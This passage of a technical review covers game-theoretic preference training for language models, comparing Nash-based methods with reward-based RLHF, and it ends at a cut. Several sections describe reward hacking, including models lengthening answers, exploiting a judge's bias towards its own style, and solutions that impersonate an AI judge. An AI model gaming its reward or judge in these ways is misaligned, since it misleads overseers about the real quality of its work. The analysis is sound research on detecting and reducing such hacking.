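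These techniques are much older than language models. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, by Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), names two algorithms that apply them to preference games. EGPO uses extragradient updates, and ONPO uses optimistic mirror descent.

The table compares the main methods in their exact form, all of which need new comparisons during training. Human annotators could supply these comparisons, but they would have to answer immediately, so developers normally use a learned preference model.

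| Method | Opponent | Each step stays close to | What provably converges | Feedback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO, SPPO, DNO | current policy | current policy | average policy, original game | estimated win rates |
| Nash-MD | mixture of current policy and μ | the same mixture | final policy, regularised game | preference probabilities |
| Online IPO | current policy | μ | no rate, but only the regularised Nash policy is stable | winner of each pair |
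| INPO | current policy | current policy and μ | final policy, regularised game | winner of each pair |
| MPO | current policy | current policy and a moving reference | final policy, original game | preference probabilities |

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

In the regularised game, the duality gap mentioned earlier is

DualGap(π) = max over π₁ of P_τ(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P_τ(π ≻ π₂)

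The first term is the highest payoff any rival can get against π, and the second is the lowest payoff a rival can hold π to. They sum to 1, so the gap is twice the first term minus 1. Without a penalty, a policy whose strongest rival beats it 58.6% of the time has a duality gap of 0.172.

The strongest rival to a language model is hard to find. Developers can train a rival against a frozen copy of the policy, but each check may take as much compute as a training run. If the rival does badly, the policy may be close to the equilibrium, or the rival's training may have failed. Tests against existing models are also inconclusive, because a stronger rival may exist. Both approaches therefore give only a lower bound on the policy's gap from the equilibrium.

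The regularised game has a formula for the best rival's payoff, τ log E_μ[exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)] + τ KL(π ‖ μ), which needs only samples from μ. But rare responses can dominate the average. Suppose τ = 0.008, π is still equal to μ, and all responses tie except a one-in-a-million response that beats the rest 70% of the time. The true gap is 0.18. A sample of 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of missing the rare one, in which case the estimated gap would be zero.

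### From the theorems to real training runs

The theorems assume exact preferences and a policy that can set the probability of every response separately (a tabular policy). They also need many rounds. The equilibrium policy makes no response more than exp(1/τ) times as likely as μ does, so the starting model already satisfies KL(π* ‖ μ) ≤ 1/τ. INPO's bound improves on this only after about 32/τ rounds, or 320 at τ = 0.1. Zhang and colleagues trained for three rounds, and Wang and colleagues for three or four. Each round includes many gradient steps, but all the rounds together approximate only a few of the exact updates that the theorems count.

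An improvement after three rounds is therefore evidence that the training steps work, but not that the model is near an equilibrium. The preference models can also be small. SPPO used one with 0.4 billion parameters to label the training data for policies with 7 or 8 billion.

The inference-time method of Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, described earlier, avoids the convergence problem by solving a small game exactly, with no policy training. This shifts the computation to deployment, where comparing every pair among 100 responses to a single prompt takes 4,950 comparisons. The method can also only choose from the responses in the sample.

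### Finding responses the policy rarely gives

Self-play has a similar limitation, because it compares only responses that the current policy produces. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show how badly this can slow learning. They construct a game in which INPO has at least a 1 − δ chance of making no substantial progress as long as

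4n(T + 1) ≤ δ · exp(1/(4τ))

where n is the number of comparisons per round. For δ = 1/2, this means about 33,500 comparisons at τ = 0.02 and 4.7 trillion at τ = 0.008. The result is a worst case, and ordinary prompts may be much easier. But it shows that a fast convergence rate for a known game doesn't guarantee fast learning when the payoffs have to be discovered through comparisons.

Nan and colleagues' algorithm, ENPO, adds an explorer policy that looks for opponents in parts of the game with few comparisons. Each new pair contains one response from the explorer and one from an earlier version of the main policy. ENPO also rewards the main policy for keeping its own recent responses likely, which stabilises training. Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO removes the exponential dependence on 1/τ, and they use a simplified version, DENPO, to train a language model.

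The proofs assume that every comparison reflects the true preferences. If a fixed preference model makes the comparisons, an explorer that finds rare good responses sooner may also find rare ways to exploit the model sooner.

### More than two players

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* extends the game to n players. Its algorithm, MNPO, updates each player's policy from the geometric average of the other policies:

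π_i^(t+1)(y) ∝ [∏_{j≠i} π_j^(t)(y)]^(1/(n−1)) · exp(η · average over j ≠ i of P(y ≻ π_j^(t)))

If all the players are identical, MNPO's update is the same as the Hedge update, so extra players matter only when their policies differ. In practice, MNPO uses earlier versions of the model as the other players. This is meant to reduce the oscillation that can come from training against one opponent at a time, but it requires keeping several models available during training.

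The convergence guarantee again applies only to the average policy, which converges at a rate of 1/√T, and it requires all players to share one source of preferences. Wu and colleagues also tested a variant that combines several sources, but they have no proof that it converges.

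## Do models trained in the game beat models trained on a reward?

Models trained in the game win most published comparisons with models trained on a reward. But the two methods usually differ in other ways too, such as how recent the data are or how carefully researchers tuned each one. In experiments that remove most of these differences, models trained in the game sometimes win clearly, sometimes tie and sometimes lose.

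### The first test, on summaries

Munos and colleagues compared models trained in the game with models trained on a reward, using summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. At its best, the preference model agreed with people on about 78% of test pairs, and the reward model on about 76%.

The policies were smaller, with 770 million parameters. They all started from the reference policy μ, a model that had learned to imitate human-written summaries. Each policy trained for 10,000 steps. The RLHF policy had a penalty weight of 0.05, the best of five values tried. The game policies all used τ = 0.008 and differed only in their opponents.

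Munos and colleagues then made every pair of policies compete under two different judges. One was the training signal, meaning the payoff P_τ of the regularised game. The other was PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger Google language model, which they prompted to pick the better summary. The margin of error is at most 3.2 percentage points for the training signal and 2.3 for PaLM 2. The table shows the policies trained by self-play, by Nash-MD, and against μ alone, with β as the weight of μ in the opponent:

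| Policy | Against RLHF, training signal | Against RLHF, PaLM 2 | Against μ, training signal | Against μ, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play (β = 0) | 74.1% | 48.9% | 98.1% | 98.3% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | 76.9% | 59.8% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.25 | 75.2% | 51.9% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.375 | 74.4% | 56.1% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.5 | 66.1% | 50.1% | 97.9% | 98.5% |
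| Nash-MD, β = 0.625 | 45.0% | 43.6% | 97.0% | 98.2% |
| Nash-MD, β = 0.75 | 34.0% | 28.4% | 96.7% | 96.5% |
| Best response to μ (β = 1) | 16.7% | 14.8% | 93.3% | 94.3% |

Self-play beat RLHF 74.1% of the time when the training signal was the judge, but only drew with it when PaLM 2 was the judge. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 also lost much of its lead over RLHF under PaLM 2, but still won 59.8% of the time. It beat every other policy under both judges.

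### What the gap between the judges means

The training signal is a win rate adjusted by KL penalties, but the penalties explain little of the gap. The RLHF policy scored 97.5% against μ, which is its win rate minus its own penalty. A win rate can't exceed 100%, so that penalty is at most 2.5 points, apart from sampling error. Without any penalties, self-play would still have beaten RLHF at least 71.6% of the time.

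A more important reason is that self-play had an advantage under the training signal. It had trained against this preference model for 10,000 steps, while the RLHF policy had trained against a different model. Even if the two policies were equally good, each would probably win under its own signal. The 25-point drop therefore shows that much of self-play's lead came from preferences that PaLM 2's judgments don't reflect. Some of these may be errors in the preference model, which would make this preference hacking. Others may be real preferences of the human annotators that PaLM 2's judgments miss. The experiment had no human judges, who could have distinguished the two.

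The drop doesn't show that the game is easier to hack than a reward, either. To show that, one would also need to measure how far the RLHF policy leads under its own reward model and how much of that lead remains under PaLM 2.

Comparisons between two game policies avoid this problem, because both trained on the same preference model. Nash-MD with β = 0.125 beat self-play 54.7% of the time under the training signal and 59.2% under PaLM 2, so its advantage carried over to an independent judge. However, the results don't change smoothly with β. Against RLHF, Nash-MD won 59.8%, then 51.9%, then 56.1% as β rose from 0.125 to 0.375. The margins of error cover only the choice of summaries, and a second training run could well have given a different order.

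Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend the experiment to show that one method is superior. They add that a full comparison would have to include the quality of the two learned models, and that showing superiority would take a larger study. They describe the RLHF policy as a very strong baseline. With PaLM 2 as the judge, it beat μ 99.0% of the time, more often than any game policy did.

### Was the best-response policy hacking?

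The policy trained only against μ did badly, winning just 21.1% of the time against self-play with PaLM 2 as the judge. Munos and colleagues suggest that it may have been "preference hacking", adapting too closely to the preference model and to this one opponent. They write that it scored 94% against self-play, but in their table that is its score against μ.

The results suggest poor optimisation at least as much as hacking. This policy was trained to maximise its regularised payoff against μ, and it scored 93.3% on that measure. Self-play scored 98.1% and the RLHF policy scored 97.5%, although neither was trained for it. A policy that hacks its training signal should score unusually high on that signal and lower under an independent judge. This policy had the lowest training score of all the trained policies, and its score from PaLM 2 was slightly higher than its training score.

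One likely cause is that μ was too easy to beat. Once a policy wins nine comparisons in ten, most of its summaries win regardless of quality, so the comparisons give little information about which summaries are better. In self-play, the comparisons stay close and therefore informative. The steady decline in the table as β rises fits this explanation.

The best-response policy is also the closest thing in the experiment to reward training on the same signal, because its opponent never changes and a response's win rate against a fixed opponent is a score. Self-play used the same preference model, penalty weight and number of steps, and it won 78.9% of comparisons against the best-response policy with PaLM 2 as the judge. That is a large advantage for training against a changing opponent, but the best-response policy was still far from its own optimum, so the result may show only that self-play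 learns faster.

### The effect of tuning

Calandriello and colleagues, who include many of the same researchers, ran a follow-up with models of the same sizes. The preference and reward models again learned from comparisons of Reddit summaries, but the policies learned to summarise news articles. PaLM 2 was again the judge.

This time the methods that used the preference model beat the RLHF baseline by much more. Online IPO won 79.1% of the time, IPO-MD 77.8%, Nash-MD 72.9%, online SLiC 72.8%, and online DPO 72.7%. These are averages over three training runs of each method, with standard deviations of two points or less.

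However, the tuning favoured the other methods over the RLHF baseline. Calandriello and colleagues tried six penalty weights for the baseline, kept the policy that did best against the reference policy after 10,000 steps, and did not tune it further against the other methods. They trained the other methods for up to 30,000 steps, saved a checkpoint every 2,000, and kept whichever checkpoint and settings did best against the RLHF baseline. For online IPO, that meant choosing among 15 checkpoints at each of five penalty weights.

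Online IPO and self-play have the same average gradient, as explained earlier, but self-play drew with RLHF in the first experiment, while online IPO won almost four times in five in the second. The game can't explain this difference, because both methods train models in it. The second experiment used different prompts, longer training and settings tuned for each method. Online IPO also learns from both responses in each pair, which can make its steps less noisy.

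Online DPO's updates don't generally lead to the equilibrium, yet it did as well against RLHF as Nash-MD did, and the two tied in a direct comparison. Most of the lead over RLHF therefore didn't depend on solving the game. It could have come from the preference model, the tuning or the longer training.

The best evidence for the game here is that online IPO beat online DPO 60.8% of the time, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Both used the same preference model and learned from pairs of responses they had just generated, so the main difference was the loss. But part of the advantage may come from how the IPO loss limits each update, which it does even without a second player.

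Calandriello and colleagues also found that online IPO and DPO clearly outperformed their offline versions, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons. They caution that their setup strongly favours online training because the starting model could already write good summaries, which made its own responses good training data. When a game method beats offline DPO, the improvement may therefore come from training on fresh responses rather than from the game.

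### Changing only the source of the reward

Swamy and colleagues came closest to isolating the game's effect, though they used simulated robots instead of language models. They compared SPO, which rewards each attempt at a task with its win rate, with a method that uses a reward model's score instead. Both methods used the same reinforcement learning algorithm and policy networks. Both could request new comparisons throughout training, so the reward model stayed up to date.

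The results depended on the kind of preferences:

- When the comparisons followed a true score exactly, SPO matched or beat the reward model. In these tests it used about 1 million comparisons and the reward model 2.5 million, though neither method had been designed to save them.
- When some of the comparisons were randomly reversed, SPO did about as well on some tasks and noticeably worse on others. A reward model learns from many comparisons at once, which averages out random mistakes, while SPO passes them straight on to the policy.
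- When preferences were cyclic, SPO came close to the equilibrium and the reward model didn't, as described earlier.

In another test, the robot had to earn as much as possible overall while keeping its earnings in the last quarter of the attempt below a threshold. A robot that earns at a steady rate can make at most four times the threshold. SPO consistently exceeded that total by earning quickly and then slowing down, while the reward-model method often failed to. But this reward model scored each moment separately and added up the scores, so it couldn't represent a rule about only the last quarter. A single score for the whole attempt could have represented that rule. Reward models for language normally score whole responses, so they don't have this weakness.

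Swamy and colleagues also stopped updating the reward model partway through training, which is closer to standard RLHF, and the results consistently got worse. A game method that receives new feedback can therefore beat standard RLHF for reasons unrelated to equilibrium.

These experiments can't show whether the game reduces reward hacking. SPO's comparisons came directly from the true preferences, apart from the deliberate noise, so it had no learned preference model with errors to exploit. The reward-model method had to learn an approximation of those preferences. With language models, both methods usually depend on a learned model.

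### Direct Nash Optimization in practice

The best-known results for the game on general instructions come from DNO. Rosset and colleagues applied its practical version to Orca-2.5, a 7-billion-parameter model. In each of three rounds, Orca-2.5 wrote five responses to every prompt, and a teacher model, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, wrote a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo then scored all six on a six-point scale. Each training pair combined a response that scored at least five with one that scored clearly lower.

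Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently rebuilt the method and tested it on two other models, using GPT-4o as the teacher. They ran the experiments in 2024. Both groups took their prompts from UltraFeedback and tested the results on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed opponent. The table gives length-controlled win rates, which use regression to estimate what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long. The opponents and judges differ between the two columns, so the columns aren't comparable.

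| Training | Orca-2.5 (7B), against GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3.1 (8B), against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 31.7% |
| Offline DPO on existing responses | 19.5% | 37.0% |
| Teacher's answer always counts as better | 16.2% | 35.2% |
| Only pairs that the teacher's answer won | 21.6% | 38.0% |
| All of DNO's pairs at once, from the starting model | 18.6% | not tested |
| DNO without the teacher's answers | not tested | 37.0% |
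| Full DNO | 22.6% | 45.3% |

Full DNO did best in both columns. Using six rounds and ten times as many prompts, Rosset and colleagues raised Orca-2.5 to 33.1%. That is a gain of 22.3 points when both the starting and final scores are length-controlled. They report a gain of 26 points, which compares the final length-controlled score with the starting model's uncorrected 7%. On MT-Bench, a second test that GPT-4 scores out of 10, the same run raised the model's score only from 6.88 to 6.97.

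Neither study trained a model with reinforcement learning on a reward, so neither compares the game with standard RLHF. The practical version of DNO also keeps little of the game, because its DPO loss assumes a score for every response and its training pairs also come from scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored all six responses together, but six scores always form a ranking, possibly with ties, so they can't represent a cycle of preferences. The advantage over offline DPO is therefore stronger evidence about how to collect training pairs than about reaching an equilibrium.

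### Which ingredients produced the gains

Training on fresh responses seemed to help DNO. Rosset and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from DNO's three rounds and trained the starting model on them in one pass. The resulting model's length-controlled win rate was 18.6%, four points below DNO's and slightly below offline DPO's. Most of the pairs no longer came from the model being trained, but this version also kept one reference policy throughout, whereas DNO updates it every round, so the test doesn't separate the two effects.

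The answers from the teacher, GPT-4o, mattered at least as much. Tsai and colleagues tested individual ingredients using a separate DNO run with Llama that reached 43.9%, 12.2 points above the starting model. Without GPT-4o's answers, the model trained only on comparisons between its own responses, which is the part of DNO that most resembles self-play. It then gained 5.3 points, about the same as with offline DPO.

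Keeping some pairs from earlier rounds also helped. A run without them scored 35.0%, while a comparable run with them scored 44.9%. The losses from removing each ingredient overlap, so adding them up wouldn't show how much each one contributed to the gain. Other choices made little difference. The win rate varied by only 2.1 points across runs with one to seven responses per prompt, even though the number of training pairs varied tenfold.

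Each of these figures comes from a single training run. Tsai and colleagues tried two learning rates at the start of each experiment, and the choice changed win rates against an older version of GPT-4 by 5 to 10 points, as much as most of the ingredients did. They also ran SPPO and online DPO, and both ended up slightly worse than the starting model, but they draw no conclusions about these methods because they had hardly tuned them.

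### Longer answers and a familiar judge

Training with DNO makes answers longer. Tsai and colleagues trained two models with it, and the average response grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters for Llama and from 1,375 to 7,506 for Mistral 7B. Rosset and colleagues found that responses at least doubled in length after the first round. They interpret the added length as effort wasted on a misleading signal and note that many researchers suspect it is a form of reward hacking.

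Length accounts for part of DNO's lead over offline DPO. Orca-2.5 trained with DNO was 6.8 points ahead before length control and 3.1 points ahead after.

The length correction may be unreliable for very long answers. Before the correction, the win rate was 40.9% for the Llama run without the teacher's answers and 41.8% for the full method, so the seven-point difference appears only after it. Strangely, the correction raised the score of the full method, whose answers averaged 5,324 characters, and lowered the score of the other run, whose answers were half as long. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge they haven't checked the correction on answers of this length.

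The choice of judge is another problem. In the first DNO study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the teacher's answers, scored the candidates, supplied the opposing answers in the test and judged the result. In the main runs of the second study, GPT-4o did all four. Language models tend to favour text that resembles their own, so a model that learns to write like GPT-4o may score higher when GPT-4o is the judge without giving better answers. This bias can also favour DNO over offline DPO, because DNO trains directly on the judge's own answers, while the offline data came from many models.

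Tsai and colleagues tested part of this by using Llama 3.1 70B to score the candidates. The gain against GPT-4o fell from 13.6 points to 8.4. The 5.2-point difference may have come from GPT-4o's better scoring or from its bias toward its own style. The test can't separate the two because GPT-4o was still the final judge. They also cite research on this bias, known as preference leakage. By that research's measure, the bias averaged about 24% when the judge and the source of the training data were the same model, and 3–9% when they only belonged to the same family.

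After DNO, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model also outscored the 70-billion-parameter version, 45.3% to 41.4%. This is limited evidence for the game, because SimPO, an offline relative of DPO, had done the same for an earlier Llama model, as Tsai and colleagues point out. They also mention an experiment in which a single fixed response, written to fool the judge, scored 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2 without answering any of the questions.

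### What a fairer comparison would need

A fairer test would train one policy in the game against a preference model and the other on a reward model fitted to that preference model's predictions, so that both methods received the same information. Both policies would train on fresh responses, with the same algorithm and the same amount of tuning. People, or at least a model from another family, would then compare answers of similar length. To measure hacking, researchers would also compare each policy's lead under its own training signal with its lead under these independent judges.

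The test would also need preferences that no single score can explain, such as cyclic ones. If a score did explain them, the game and the reward would have the same solution, as shown earlier, unless a KL penalty or another limit on the policy made the solutions differ. Any other difference would come from how quickly or reliably each method learns. Tsai and colleagues say they didn't test cyclic preferences, and the other language-model experiments described here didn't either. The only direct evidence on the case the game was designed for comes from small simulations by Swamy and colleagues.

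## Does over-optimisation still appear when training continues?

Most of the self-play runs described so far lasted three or four rounds, which may be too short for over-optimisation to appear. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) extended one of these methods, SPPO, to nine rounds. The model stopped improving after the third round and was clearly worse by the eighth.

### Nine rounds of self-play

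The starting model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. In each round, PairRM, SPPO's preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, compared five of its responses to every prompt. SPPO has no penalty for leaving the reference policy, so nothing like the exp(1/τ) limit applies. After each round, Tang and colleagues measured the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2:

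| Round | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 |
| 1 | 26.4% | 24.0% | 1,802 |
| 2 | 28.4% | 27.4% | 1,909 |
| 3 | 29.2% | 29.8% | 2,051 |
| 4 | 28.5% | 30.2% | 2,257 |
| 5 | 27.9% | 30.1% | 2,301 |
| 6 | 28.0% | 31.0% | 2,435 |
| 7 | 25.5% | 28.3% | 2,471 |
| 8 | 22.9% | 28.3% | 2,691 |
| 9 | 24.5% | 28.6% | 3,402 |

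By round 8, the model had lost about half of its length-controlled gain. The raw win rate rose until round 6 and then fell less sharply, by under three points, while the answers kept getting longer. Much of the length-controlled decline therefore comes from answers getting longer without winning more comparisons.

With 805 test prompts, a win rate near 25% has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Chance could explain the small drops in rounds 4 to 6, but it is unlikely to explain the larger drop in rounds 7 to 9.

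Tang and colleagues suggest over-optimisation as the cause. To confirm it, they would also have to show that PairRM's scores for the model kept rising while its quality fell, but they don't report those scores round by round. Munos and colleagues did compare their training signal with an independent judge, but only at the end of training. Overfitting to repeated prompts could instead explain the decline. Tang and colleagues divided their roughly 60,000 prompts into three sets and used one per round to prevent overfitting. The decline began in round 4, when the model presumably started training on prompts it had already seen.

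### Adding a penalty

RSPO adds a penalty for departing from the reference policy μ to the SPPO loss, with a weight λ. For the usual KL penalty, Tang and colleagues use the squared log-ratio, so the loss for each sampled response is

(log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2))² + λ(log(π(y)/μ(y)))²

Setting the derivative to zero shows what the penalty does:

log π(y) = [log π_t(y) + λ log μ(y) + η(P̂(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)] / (1 + λ)

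At λ = 0.5, the value used for Mistral, each round starts from a geometric mixture with a weight of 2/3 on the current policy and 1/3 on μ. INPO uses the same kind of target.

They also tried a χ² penalty and the forward KL divergence, KL(μ ‖ π). The forward version averages over μ's responses instead of π's, so it penalises a policy for neglecting answers that μ often gives. These are the length-controlled win rates after three rounds:

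| Penalty | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Length of Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SPPO) | 28.5% | 38.8% | 2,066 |
| χ² | 30.0% | – | – |
| KL | 34.2% | 43.7% | 2,504 |
| Forward KL | – | 36.6% | 1,948 |
| KL and forward KL | 35.4% | 41.8% | 2,465 |

The SPPO figure for Mistral comes from Wu and colleagues' published model. The best of the replication's nine rounds reached 29.2%, still six points below the 35.4% from the combined penalty. On a smaller model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, the KL penalty added only 1.3 points.

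Forward KL shortened the answers but also won fewer comparisons. On Mistral it worked well when combined with the ordinary KL penalty, because it offset some of the length that came with that penalty. The χ² penalty, which Huang and colleagues had favoured on theoretical grounds, helped little. Tang and colleagues had to clip its gradients to keep training stable, which may have weakened the penalty.

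### Did the penalty reduce hacking?

Other results in *RSPO* make it doubtful that the higher scores show the penalty prevented over-optimisation. After three rounds, the model with the combined penalty beat the SPPO model in 57% of comparisons judged by PairRM. If the penalty had worked by stopping the policy from exploiting PairRM, we would expect that win rate to be 50% or lower. The penalised model instead did better on both the training signal and the independent test, so the penalty seems to have helped the policy optimise.

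One possible reason is that SPPO's answers to the same prompt became slightly more alike from round to round, and a policy learns little from comparing five nearly identical answers. The answers of models trained with a KL penalty became more varied. This is the opposite of what people usually expect from a KL penalty, and Tang and colleagues suggest that it happens when the reference policy itself gives several quite different kinds of good answer.

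Stronger KL penalties lengthened the trained model's answers. This also counts against the simplest account, because a pull towards a reference policy with short answers should have shortened them.

The tables also don't establish what happens later. Tang and colleagues report that the KL penalty mitigated the decline in later rounds, but they tabulate the penalised models' results for only three rounds, while SPPO was still improving. The six-point gap therefore appeared before there was any decline for the penalty to prevent.

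There is some evidence that PairRM's errors hurt performance. When Tang and colleagues replaced it with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, SPPO on Llama did about as well without a KL penalty as it had with PairRM and a penalty. Pessimistic training is meant to account for which of PairRM's judgements are unreliable, which a KL penalty doesn't do.

### A synthetic example

To show how a penalty could prevent over-optimisation, Tang and colleagues also built a small game in which the players pick numbers instead of policies. One player picks x to make the payoff small, and the other picks y to make it large:

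f(x, y) = αx²/2 + (x − 1)(y − 1) − αy²/2

The true payoff has α = 2, which puts the equilibrium at x = 0.6 and y = −0.2. The learner has access only to a faulty version with α = 1, whose equilibrium is at x = 1 and y = 0. Training starts at a reference point on the far side of the true equilibrium. Without a penalty, the players move towards the faulty equilibrium, but a well-tuned penalty makes them stop closer to the true one.

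The result depends on where the reference point is. Tang and colleagues placed the true equilibrium between the reference point and the faulty equilibrium, so a pull back towards the reference point moved the players towards the true equilibrium. If the reference point had been on the other side of the faulty equilibrium, the same pull would have moved them further from the true one. They argue that their arrangement reasonably represents preference training, because errors in a preference model usually have no particular connection with the reference policy. That lack of connection makes the arrangement possible, but doesn't show that it is typical.

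### The comparison with iterative DPO

*RSPO* also reproduces results for DPO repeated in rounds from the same starting model. DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 23.8% to 24.2% and then fell to 22.3%, while SPPO's rose from 24.8% to 26.9% and then to 28.5%. On these numbers, DPO began to decline a round earlier than SPPO, which might suggest that the game delays over-optimisation.

This comparison is weak evidence. DPO's fall of 1.9 points is only slightly larger than the standard error of a single score, and it comes from one sequence of models. Another iterative DPO model, from Snorkel AI, reached 26.4% after three rounds with PairRM, so two versions of iterative DPO differ by more than that decline. Like SPPO, iterative DPO learns from comparisons of fresh responses, so the comparison is between two loss functions. It doesn't show how long a policy trained on a reward model's scores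 would have kept improving.

### A pairwise judge for mathematics

A better test needs answers that researchers can check. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems for this reason in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model rather than a person judges the responses. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers and stayed fixed during training.

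In the standard version, the judge read one solution at a time and decided whether its final answer was right. The reward was the share of eight independent verdicts that accepted the solution. The policy learned to exploit this judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or commented on the verdict. The reward kept rising while accuracy fell.

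Kenton and colleagues then tried a pairwise version. The judge saw two of the policy's solutions to the same problem and chose the better one, which received a reward of 1 while the other received 0. They hoped that a correct solution would make it harder for an incorrect one to fool the judge. Instead, the policy exploited the pairwise judge faster than it had exploited the judge of single solutions.

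The payoff is essentially the same as SPO's, a win rate against the policy's own responses, so this is unusually direct evidence about self-play with a fallible judge. But the experiment was preliminary, and it used the whole dataset for training, with no separate validation set. The baseline was also trained on the whole dataset, and it used seven verdicts per solution instead of eight so that both versions used the same total number of judgements. Kenton and colleagues didn't examine in detail how the policy exploited the pairwise judge.

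Their general explanation is that the judge chose solutions for reasons other than correctness. A pairwise reward makes such reasons matter more. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct and the two solutions in a pair are independent. Then both are correct 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time, so correctness can't decide the winner in 58% of pairs. The real share is probably higher, because solutions to the same problem tend to succeed or fail together. The judge still has to pick a winner in these pairs, so any bias towards, say, confident wording determines the reward. A judge of single solutions can accept both or reject both, so the reward doesn't favour either.

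### Debate as a different kind of game

The main experiment in the same paper also used two players, with much better results. The generator wrote a solution, the critic read it and wrote an objection, and the judge read both before deciding whether to accept the solution. The generator received a reward of r, the share of the judge's votes that accepted the solution, and the critic received 1 − r. A single model learned both roles.

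Without the critic, accuracy on validation problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, but with the critic it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. This matters because developers who can't check answers don't know when to stop training. A model trained on rewards from an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between training without it and training with the checker.

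Kenton and colleagues also tracked how well the judge's verdicts correlated with whether the solutions were correct. This correlation fell steadily without a critic but stayed stable for much longer with one. Some of the delay may reflect slower training, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and only about half of each batch trained the model to write solutions. But slower training alone would not obviously produce a higher peak.

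The benefit depended on keeping the critiques short. With no word limit, they grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think a policy trained by debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players.

When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, even in short critiques, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply to the critique brought accuracy back almost to the level reached with the stronger judge and no reply.

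The opponent in debate is a critic who gives the judge information about the solution under review, such as a skipped step or an unsupported claim, whereas the opponent in the preference game is a rival solution that only gives the judge an alternative. If the two solutions reach different answers, the judge learns that at least one is wrong, but not which. If a solution wins by impersonating the judge, a critic gains by pointing this out, while a rival may gain by impersonating the judge more convincingly.

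The critic also had to keep learning. In preliminary tests, results with a critic that didn't train were similar to or worse than those without a critic. An opponent that improves can therefore help against reward hacking, as supporters of the preference game hoped, but in this case the opponent got better at finding faults.

### Win rates as rewards for images

Several studies outside mathematics report that pairwise rewards reduce reward hacking. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. The model generated eight images for each prompt, a judge compared every pair, and each image's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. The alternative rewards were scores from existing reward models, including HPSv2 and UnifiedReward.

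Training on HPSv2's scores produced garish, oversaturated images from about step 160, and training on UnifiedReward's scores made images unnaturally dark. In both cases the scores kept rising. Training on the pairwise judge's win rates produced neither fault.

The most useful experiment in the paper kept UnifiedReward but converted its eight scores into win rates, so that an image beat every image with a lower score. This greatly reduced the darkening. Both versions used the same reward model, so the change in payoff must have caused the reduction.

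The table below includes UniGenBench, a test that the same researchers built, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro checks whether an image meets the requirements in its prompt. ImageReward and the aesthetic score come from models that were not used in training.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 61.3 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2's scores | 58.8 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
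| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.6 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward's scores | 64.3 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.5 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Converting to win rates made little difference to these numbers. The larger gain came with the pairwise judge, a separate model that reasons before it decides and may just be a better judge. ImageReward and the aesthetic score also rated the oversaturated HPSv2 images above those of the starting model, so neither is good at detecting this kind of hacking. The evidence that hacking declined is therefore mainly example images.

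Wang and colleagues attribute the effect to the training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If eight similar images have almost the same score, this division turns tiny differences into large ones. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates avoid the problem because they are more spread out.

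That can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too. Four images with scores of 3.10, 3.11, 3.12 and 3.13 have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 whether it uses the scores or the win rates.

Converting scores to win rates limits the effect of outliers. In a group of eight, an image that scores far above the rest can have an advantage of up to 2.65. When win rates are calculated from eight different scores, the highest possible advantage is 1.53. This protection again comes from the bounded payoff and doesn't require an equilibrium. However, the conversion doesn't remove a consistent bias. If UnifiedReward always scored the darkest image highest, that image would still win every comparison.

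Wang and colleagues also reversed one comparison in ten at random, which lowered the UniGenBench result only from 69.5 to 67.9. Random errors partly cancel out over seven comparisons per image, whereas reward hacking exploits systematic errors.

*ReinDriveGen* (2026) made a similar comparison with generated driving scenes. Pairwise rewards produced vehicles with fewer artefacts and more realistic shapes and lighting than separate scores did. But the test covered five scenarios with 200 training steps each, and the researchers judged the results by eye.

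### Pairwise judges for writing

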